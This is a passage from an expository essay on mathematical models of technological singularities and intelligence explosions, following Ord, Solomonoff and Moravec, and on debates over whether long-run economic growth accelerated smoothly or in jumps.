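The middle curve stays finite at every date because its doubling times shrink too slowly. The first four doublings take about 26, 17, 13 and 10 years, and the nth eventually takes about 50/n years. The total time therefore grows in proportion to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so endless doublings would take endless time.

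A small change to the formula can determine whether growth reaches infinity by a fixed date. Squaring the logarithmic factor, to give A(1 + ln A)², makes the curve reach infinity in year 50. Moravec also multiplied A(1 + ln A) by a further factor, the logarithm of the logarithm, and found an even faster curve that does not reach infinity by any fixed date. Raising that last factor to any power above 1 makes the curve do so, and the pattern continues with each further logarithm.

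How fast a curve grows before the date is a poor guide to whether it will reach infinity. If the speed of improvement is proportional to e^A, again starting from level 1 and 2% a year, the curve reaches infinity in year 50. In year 49 it is still at 4.9, below the A(1 + ln A) curve, which never becomes infinite. One second before infinity, it has reached about 22. The curve for A(1 + ln A)² becomes infinite on the same date, but it has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10^21 by year 49.

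Ord thinks a feedback of A log A is possible if the two factors have separate causes. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. But small changes in the returns to research would push growth out of the narrow gap between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date, so this is a rather special case in smooth models.

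### Feedback that comes in steps

These equations assume that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up sound from a speaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. An AI company may need months to design and train a model before that model can help build its successor.

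Ord therefore considers growth in steps:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A² and the starting level is 1, the following levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The level after ten steps has 209 digits, but it is still finite, as is every later level. If each step takes a year, the smooth equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

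The generation time is the time one trip around the loop takes. If it is fixed, A stays finite at every date however large the gains are, just as the stock of inventions did when people combined them in steps of fixed length. The same is true if generation times vary but never fall below some minimum. They can even shrink towards zero without producing a singularity, if they shrink slowly enough. If the steps take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, about 12,000 of them fit in the first ten years, but the number before any date is still finite.

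Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let T_n be the generation time of step n and ΔA_n the gain from it. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

If the generation times have a finite sum and the total gain is unlimited, infinitely many steps finish by a fixed date, and A passes every level before then. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many steps happen before any date, and if the total gain is limited, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many steps.

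Larger gains can't make up for steps that shorten too slowly. If the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows enormously but stays finite at every date. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n, A becomes infinite after about 100.6 years. In this second case, A gains only about 69 in the first 50 years and 516 in the first 100, and the rest of the growth comes in the last seven months.

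A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough for a singularity. If every step takes a month but the gain per step grows from 10% to 100% to a thousandfold, the doubling time approaches zero but A stays finite. A singularity requires the length of the steps to approach zero quickly enough.

### Computers that speed up their own improvement

The best-known example of shrinking generation times comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of improving computers, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which the AI does this work. If the first doubling takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast and about a day and a half remains. This assumes that every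 doubling needs the same amount of research. If each needed 1.5 times as much as the one before, the doublings would take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years, and so on, and speed would become infinite after eight years. If each needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years, so growth would be exponential.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model that includes money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once AI researchers match them in number. Let c be the size of the whole research community, with the human one as 1, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers:

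dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac, where a = (ln 2)/4

Starting from c = 1 and x = 1, these combine into:

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If R = 1, one year's spending at the starting prices buys as much AI research capacity as the entire human community has, and c becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the gain in research capacity comes from computers getting cheaper.

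Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity, and he identified the weakest assumption in his equations as the continued fall in the price of computing. Like Kurzweil's later argument, that assumption relied on a succession of radically new technologies, and his only reason to expect more of them was past performance. But he thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. A community of that size might produce a century's worth of discoveries in a year.

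*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) examines how much faster each generation of technology has to be for growth to reach infinity by a fixed date. Moravec assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so speed grows exponentially with knowledge. He considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, but growth still reached infinity by a fixed date when he considerably weakened the link between knowledge and speed.

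Ord restates Moravec's later result in terms of generations. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce the next. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are 2, 2/4, 2/9 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the times are 2, 2/2, 2/3 and so on. A thousand generations then take 15 years, a million take 29, and there is no singularity. The boundary lies just above n log n, with the same endless series of logarithms as before. Speed can therefore grow more slowly than exponentially from one generation to the next and still become infinite by a fixed date, provided each generation takes less time as the machines get faster.

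### How short can the loop become?

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are slow because they involve factories and physical experiments. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to design. Better methods for training AI models can take months to develop. A model can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) within seconds, but it would probably run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same.

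A smooth equation with a fixed delay also has no singularity. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) describes the method of steps, a way to solve such equations that shows why. Suppose the speed of improvement depends only on the level of technology one year earlier. The coming year's gains then depend on levels that are already fixed, so their total is finite. Those new levels determine the following year's gains, which are finite for the same reason, and so on for every later year.

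This argument needs a minimum delay, not just a long average delay. In *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, the mathematician Yu Ichida (2026) studied growth that depends on a fading memory of all earlier levels. If the speed of growth is proportional to the pth power of this memory, the level reaches infinity at a finite date whenever p is above 1. Ichida had already shown in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) that this happens however weak the memory is and however slowly it fades. Even if the average delay is ten years, a small part of the effect is immediate, and that is enough to make the level reach infinity at a finite date.

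Every technology takes some time to have an effect, so Ord's conclusion still holds. But Ichida's result shows that slow factories alone would not prevent something close to a singularity if faster loops could keep producing improvements without them. The speed of the fastest loop that doesn't run out of improvements matters more than the typical generation time.

### The phases of an explosion

If each generation takes some minimum time, growth becomes exponential instead of running to infinity. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, so computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. After that, their speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold improvement every year, compared with one doubling in two years at the start.

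Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to look roughly like this. Capability at first grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, making growth temporarily super-exponential. Once generation times approach their minimum, growth settles into a faster exponential if each step still improves capability by the same percentage, or becomes linear if each step adds a fixed amount.

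Capability eventually levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could be a limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world. But growth might stop much earlier, at a limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, far below the best that physics allows.

Growth on this path never reaches infinity, but it passes two other kinds of special point. The growth mode changes with the move from human to machine speed, and the later slowdown contains an inflection point. How suddenly the mode changes depends on how quickly generation times fall, which the theorem does not determine.

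Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the default outcome. This is convincing as a comparison between the two kinds of super-exponential growth, because a singularity requires generation times to shrink toward zero. But it gives no reason to expect super-exponential growth in the first place. Growth without a singularity can also be very fast. The stepwise version of the square law is finite at every date, yet it exceeds three million in only five steps. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, since it would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

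### Which scale measures progress?

The equations treat A as a number, but there is no agreed unit of intelligence or technology, and the choice of scale can turn one kind of growth into another. In chess's Elo rating system, for example, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a chess program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by 1.78 every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, and it is hard to say which scale is the natural one.

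Taking a logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth and double exponential growth into exponential growth. Whether technology is growing super-exponentially therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Taking a logarithm doesn't remove a singularity, because if A passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. For example, the slow e^A curve is 1 plus the logarithm of the A² curve, and both become infinite in year 50. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date.

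An infinity can be harmless, depending on what is being measured. Suppose an AI system fails at 4% of its tasks this year, then 3%, 2%, 1% and finally none in the years that follow. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. Nothing dramatic happens in the last year, when the system stops making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord compares this to an infinity in an early description of a black hole's edge, which physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

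The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a similar weakness. It measures the longest task, in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length that resemble those in the test. But the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and other systems might solve much harder problems. Efficiency can mislead in the same way. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but perhaps not those whose answers can't be checked automatically, since much recent progress in AI has relied on such checks.

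### What a finite record can't show

The integral test covers every level up to infinity, so a finite record can't show whether growth passes it. Growth might follow the square law up to the highest level yet observed and then become exponential, in which case there is no singularity. A period of slow growth doesn't rule out a singularity either. In the square-law example that reaches infinity in year 50, if improvement between levels 2 and 4 ran at a tenth of its normal speed, that doubling would take 125 years instead of 12.5. Growth would still reach infinity, but in the middle of year 163.

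Growth whose rate keeps rising may or may not reach infinity by a fixed date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

Measurement error makes the problem worse when r is close to the boundary. After 49 years, a technology with r = 1.1 has grown 2.8-fold and one with r = 1 has grown 2.7-fold, a difference that few historical statistics could detect. The evidence can also come late, as in one of Moravec's 1999 models, where people keep improving computers at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more to the work. Suppose speed doubles every two years at first. Ten years before speed becomes infinite, computers are only about 3% faster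 than that trend predicts. They are 21% faster five years before and 3.4 times as fast one year before.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) is more optimistic about testing and proposes estimating r from records of AI progress. Here r is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. A result above 1 would be a warning sign of a runaway, and a result of 1 or less would be evidence against one. Ord agrees that such estimates are some evidence, but only about the capability levels observed so far.

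The estimate also depends on the scale, although Jafari and colleagues say that rescaling the benchmarks doesn't affect it. If capability grows exponentially and now stands at 10, the estimate is exactly 1. Starting the scale 10 points lower would add 10 to every value and raise the current estimate to 2, which would look like a sign of runaway growth. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate would be 0.

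Their use of physical limits is more promising. If limits on electricity or computer memory mean the growth rate can never exceed some maximum, the integral is infinite and a singularity is impossible, whatever the recent trend. Unlike a fitted power, such a limit also applies at levels nobody has reached yet. Generation times could provide the same kind of evidence, because a step that must include a physical experiment can't be shorter than the experiment. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

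## Does long-run economic history show smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

A finite record can show how growth has sped up so far, but not whether it will ever reach infinity. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas in ancient times a doubling took many centuries. On one account, the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy throughout history, which makes growth hyperbolic. On another, the rate stayed nearly constant for thousands of years at a time and jumped twice, with farming and with the industrial revolution. Both sides measure technology by its effects, using either population or the total value of what people produce.

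### From people to ideas to more people

The account of smooth acceleration relies on a feedback loop. A larger population contains more potential inventors. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a plough or a field, so a good idea raises output wherever it spreads. The extra output feeds more people, who have more ideas.

The link from output to population comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this for the years 1 to 1500 in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. They found that places with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but their people were not noticeably richer.

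Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into a simple model. Output depends on technology, A, and population, p, while the amount of land stays fixed:

output = A × p^α

The power α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land each add less than the one before. Technology improves faster when there are more people to improve it:

growth rate of A = g × p

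Here g is the research productivity of one person. Population adjusts until output per person returns to subsistence. If α is two thirds, technology that is 10% better supports 33% more people, so population grows about three times as fast as technology. Technology's growth rate is proportional to population, so population's growth rate is too. Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which makes population in the model reach infinity in finite time.

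The result still holds if ideas get harder to find. Kremer shows that if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with p^(2/3), so growth is slower but still hyperbolic.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve of this kind to world population. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they used 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years. They reasoned that animals in a crowded habitat mostly compete, whereas people can talk to each other and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their best fit was:

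population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was evidently a joke, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

| Start of year | Population on the curve (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
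| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

This forecast was good for three decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still slightly above the predicted curve in 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and the predicted doomsday. Population fell below the curve soon afterwards, and the day passed uneventfully with about 8.3 billion people alive.

Population growth had begun to slow long before the slowdown was visible in the totals. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak in the growth rate to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and by 2020 the rate had halved. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so more output stopped leading to more people. In Kremer's fuller model, which allows for this, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes slowly rise, and birth rates fall once incomes are high enough.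 The failed forecast is therefore evidence against extrapolating population, but not against the claim that more people have more ideas.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer compared world population with its growth rate at 37 dates from one million BC to 1980. The growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Average population growth also rose before industrialization, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.073% a year between then and 1600.

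His other test compares regions that rising seas separated at the end of the ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by 1500, and they did. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. If technology were unrelated to size, the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order only one time in 24.

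This is modest support for the loop, because four regions can differ in many ways besides size, including which local plants and animals people could domesticate. The order is also less clear for population density, which should rise with technology in the model, because Kremer's range for Tasmania, 0.018 to 0.074 people per square kilometre, includes mainland Australia's 0.026. Even if larger regions did advance faster, their growth could have come in jumps.

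### A curve through 12,000 years of output

Population stopped following the curve, but output might still follow it, because output depends on how much each person produces as well as on the number of people. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, written in 2020 and posted as a preprint in 2026, Roodman fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BCE. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year, or $400 for each of 4 million people, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

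In the model, the growth rate has a part that rises with the level of output, Y, a small constant part for decay, and random shocks:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + shocks

A plague or a lucky invention changes the level of output and so affects all later growth. Growth is exponential if the scale effect, B, is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

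When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, output reached infinity in nearly every simulated future. The median year was 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Runs that started in 10,000 BCE varied far more. In one, output took off before 3000 BCE, perhaps because someone invented the wheel a thousand years early, and in others it had not taken off by 5000 CE. So an underlying tendency for growth to accelerate smoothly does not make the date of an industrial revolution inevitable.

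Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks his model predicts it because the model leaves things out, such as the time inventions take to spread and changes in how much people invest. The economy also depends on energy and natural resources. When he added to the model a resource that economic activity uses up, output began to explode as before and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or shrink.

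The curve fits 12,000 years of estimates well overall but misses the most important change in growth. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, adding the earlier data each time, output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, these percentiles would vary at random, so three high results in a row suggest that the 19th century broke with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, output has been persistently lower than the model predicts.

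Recent growth has fallen far short of the smooth curve. A curve with this scale effect that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019. Actual output had taken 19 years to double by then, which is an average of less than 4% a year.

The predicted date has also moved. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047. He also tried an older series by the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), which gave a median of 2022.

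### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known alternative to the smooth curve is Robin Hanson's account of three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) extends the pattern to a fourth mode. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the next jump will be about as large as the previous two.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
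|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |
| Next mode | 9 to 16 days | 144- to 246-fold |

A change of growth mode doesn't need a sudden event. Suppose that 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year and the other 1% grows by 2%. The whole economy's annual growth rises from 0.12% at first to 0.4% after 150 years, 1% after 240 years (when the two parts are equal in size) and 1.9% after 400 years, even though neither part accelerates. The economic historian Anton Howes similarly points out that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was agriculture.

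Hanson also estimates when the next mode might begin. In his fit, output doubled about nine times during the hunting mode and seven or eight times during the farming mode. If the industrial mode lasts eight or nine doublings of 15 years each, it would take 120 to 135 years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the economy to switch to doubling every month or faster within a century or so, with the switch taking less than five years.

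A passage quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* makes clear that this inference holds only if the modes are real and the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Two earlier transitions are too few to show how much such jumps normally vary. Hanson also concedes that the data on the hunting and early farming eras are poor.

The industrial mode has not grown as the fit requires. Hanson wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that output had been doubling about every fifteen years and was slowly approaching a doubling time of six. Growth has since slowed instead. If output in the present mode doubles every fifteen or twenty years rather than every six, the jump to this mode was much smaller than 144-fold, and the next doubling time in the table should be months, not days.

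Roodman objects on theoretical grounds that the model adds up several exponentials that all started at the beginning. Taken literally, it implies that industry was already growing among our ancestors two million years ago but was still too small to see. In the model, the economy's present state also doesn't determine what happens next.

Hanson also points out that a sequence of jumps can lead to a singularity. If the next mode doubles every 16 days and lasts for nine doublings, it ends in less than five months. If each mode after that is 144 times faster than the one before, the first would last a day, the second about ten minutes, and infinitely many would fit into the same five months. Hanson predicts only one more mode, but the pattern gives no reason for it to stop there.

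### How good are the numbers?

Both accounts depend on estimates of how many people were alive thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined where these estimates come from and found most of them extremely unreliable. For instance, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

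The studies also share much of their data. Kremer took most of his early figures from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." DeLong took his population figures from Kremer, Hanson took his output series from DeLong, and Roodman went back to McEvedy and Jones, so the studies' agreement about the distant past is not independent confirmation.

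Kremer considered this problem and argued that errors at single dates would tend to hide the pattern he found, because a figure that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast. He also thought that McEvedy and Jones believed in bursts of growth followed by plateaus, so any bias in their guesses should favour jumps. Both points are reasonable, but the figures are still guesses.

Estimating output requires further guesswork. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in his series falls slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe because the survivors had more land each.

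Garfinkel also fitted only the population data up to 1700. The estimated scale effect was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which means exponential growth, as well as values that mean hyperbolic growth. So even if the data were accurate, they would not show that growth was hyperbolic before industrialization.

Some newer evidence comes from archaeologists, who count radiocarbon-dated remains in a region to roughly estimate its population in each period. In several regions, these counts show population surging within a particular millennium, which the researchers usually attribute to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel considers this weak evidence against a smooth curve and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is useless for judging the question. Paul Christiano trusts it even less, because when people change how they live, they also change how much they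 leave behind. He found that random variation around a smooth trend could produce similar surges.

### One transition or a long trend?

Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. In this view, something removed a barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop, and the economy went from slow to fast growth within a few centuries. Most prominent economic historians seem to favour some version of this view.

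Part of the case for jumps is geographical. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain and was about as advanced, but British inventors produced a very large share of the new technology. A model in which population drives invention doesn't explain that. Kremer can reply that his model describes the whole world, since ideas spread between countries. He also allows for differences in how productive each country's inventors are. But if those differences can outweigh a thirtyfold gap in population, a change in institutions or incentives could also cause a jump in world growth.

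The sources of growth also changed. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from faster-ripening rice, crops from the Americas and newly cleared or terraced land. Better machines contributed only a little. Before coal and steam, almost all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. This set a soft limit on output that later economies no longer had.

Christiano replies to Garfinkel that a model with three separate exponentials has many more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks the period with the best data favours the curve, because growth clearly accelerated over several centuries after 1500 instead of switching from one constant rate to another. If institutions, energy, education and trade all mattered and each changed at its own pace, growth should have risen gradually rather than in a jump.

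Garfinkel answers that these things did change within the same few centuries, perhaps because they were connected. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal together made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Worldwide, a transition like this would be slow and untidy, so it is compatible with gradual acceleration after 1500. The arrival of American crops in the Old World, a one-off event, also raised population in the same period.

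Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested Kremer's version, in which the growth rate is exactly proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). Growth runs to infinity for any positive B, including Roodman's own 0.55, and evidence against a B of 1 doesn't rule out a lower positive value. Garfinkel accepted this, and Roodman accepted that accelerations may be best seen as episodic, since his own model had failed to predict 19th-century growth.

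The two accounts can also be combined. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) models the same loop between people and ideas, and adds institutions that let inventors profit from their work. The loop produces a long, slow build-up, but the most important cause of the final rise in living standards is an increase in the share of output that goes to inventors. In such a history, the growth rate would rise smoothly for thousands of years and also jump.

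### What the record can decide

The evidence for the period before 1500 is too weak to choose between the accounts. In Kremer's figures, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth averaged 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second, which looks like acceleration. If the true number in the year 1 was 255 million, or 50% higher, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, which would mean growth slowed. A climate database that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty in the population estimate for that year at 75%.

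To check whether errors in the old figures mattered, Roodman raised all of those figures, then lowered them all, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this doesn't test for an error at a single date in the middle, which is more damaging because it raises estimated growth on one side of the date and lowers it on the other.

After 1500, the record is good enough to show that growth accelerated, and that it did so unevenly. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to list how long each doubling of world output took:

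| Doubling ends in | Length in years |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Under Roodman's scale effect, each doubling should take about a third less time than the one before. The third doubling after the one that took 600 years should therefore have taken about 190 years, but it took 40. This supports Garfinkel's view that something unusual happened around the industrial revolution, although it took more than a century.

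Output per person fits the smooth curve worst. Roodman applied his model to it for the world and for France, where wage and price records go back to the 13th century. Incomes stayed nearly flat for so long and then rose so quickly that, in the fitted model, a typical history explodes before 6600 BCE. Total output looks smoother mainly because it closely tracked population for most of history.

Neither account correctly predicts growth over the last fifty years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in this period fell far behind the long-run trend, which counts against a smooth hyperbola. Output has also not approached the six-year doubling time in Hanson's fit. A single transition that is now complete fits this period best, but partly because it makes no precise prediction about how fast growth should be afterwards.

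The choice between the two accounts matters less for predicting future growth than it might seem, because both allow for another acceleration. Christiano draws only a loose conclusion from the smooth view, that growth has accelerated before on a timescale of a few doublings of output and may do so again. Garfinkel prefers the jumps, and thinks that two past jumps would, on their own, make another more likely than not. Kremer attributes past acceleration to a loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more new ideas. More output stopped bringing more people in the 1960s, so if Kremer is right, growth would accelerate again only if output led to new ideas in some other way.

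## Why has growth in the richest countries been steady?

Roodman puts the growth of US output per person at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives about 2% a year since 1900 for the richest economies and sees no sign of an increase. Technology kept accumulating over this period, with the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and computers. If each advance makes the next one easier, growth in these countries should have sped up.

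Output per person in the richest countries has grown about 29-fold since 1820, at 1.7% a year, and the amount added each year has grown by the same factor. The growth rate itself has not risen, so growth looks exponential rather than double exponential or hyperbolic.

### Richer people had fewer children

Growth has been steady partly because of the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. Extra output no longer led to extra people, which broke the loop in Kremer's model. Davidson dates the break in the leading economies to about 1880.

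The blogger Scott Alexander describes the same change as the singularity being "cancelled" around 1960, when the doubling time of world output stopped shrinking. In his account, economies used to turn extra output into more people, whereas industrial economies turn much of it into machines such as tractors, which do the work of many farmhands but can't invent anything.

His chart makes the break look sharper than it was. It spaces dates by the logarithm of the number of years before 2020, which stretches out the last few decades. If the axis counts back from 2100 instead, the recent points bunch together and a straight line nearly fits them. The 1960 date also fits the world as a whole better than it fits the richest countries, where growth per person stopped rising around 1900.

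The demographic transition can't be the whole explanation for steady growth. The world has nearly three times as many people as in 1960, so in Kremer's simplest model technology should be improving nearly three times as fast, even if rising output no longer increases population.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, who later wrote the model of ideas as recipes, proposed that research gets harder as technology advances:

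dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is its yearly gain.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ and β mean the same as in Ord's model of AI research: λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β how quickly research gets harder.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

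g = δL^λ / A^β

If research effort grows by n a year, the top of this fraction grows by λn. If technology grows by g, the bottom grows by βg. The growth rate is constant only when the two are equal, and setting λn = βg gives:

g = λn/β

For example, if research effort grows by 4% a year and λ/β is one half, technology grows by 2% a year. The feedback from technology to research is too weak to sustain this growth by itself, so the number of researchers has to keep growing.

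The model also explains why growth would return to its usual rate after a disturbance. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 2 and something pushes growth up to 3%. Research then gets harder faster than the growing number of researchers can offset, so growth falls to about 2.4% after 17 years and continues towards 2%. Suddenly doubling the number of researchers would raise growth to 4%, but growth would again drift back to 2%, leaving the level of technology about 41% higher than it would otherwise have been.

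Steady growth in technology therefore requires steady growth in research effort. Jones suggests that this ultimately comes from population growth. But Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about the same rate.

Research effort could keep growing because a larger share of people became researchers. Ekerdt and Wu (2024, *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*) find that researchers' share of the US labour force has tripled since the 1960s. That share can't rise forever, and they note that Jones's later work treats recent growth as a transition that only looks steady. So Jones's equation shows how growth can be steady, but two centuries of nearly constant growth may be partly luck. Roodman also thinks theory explains acceleration more easily than constant growth, and that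 the steady period could be a temporary departure of a century or so.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) looked for direct evidence that research gets harder. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a million researchers once produced 2% growth a year and four million now produce the same 2%, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was. To include spending on equipment, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers.

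Computer chips are a well-known example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by about 35% a year, in line with Moore's law. But research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers by the end as at the start.

| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |
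| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | up 5-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Heart disease, counting clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

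The table uses the number of new approvals each year for drugs and the years of life saved for heart disease, rather than percentage growth. Research productivity also fell by about 10% a year on average among the listed US companies sampled.

The decline has exceptions. Besides the cotton result, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. The gain from each published clinical trial then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. In some fields, ideas may get easier to find before they get harder to find.

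A decline in research productivity within each field wouldn't matter much if people kept opening new fields, as they did with steam, electricity and semiconductors. Figures for the whole US economy should include the gains from new fields. Bloom and colleagues measure these gains by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. They find that the US has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep TFP growing at a constant rate.

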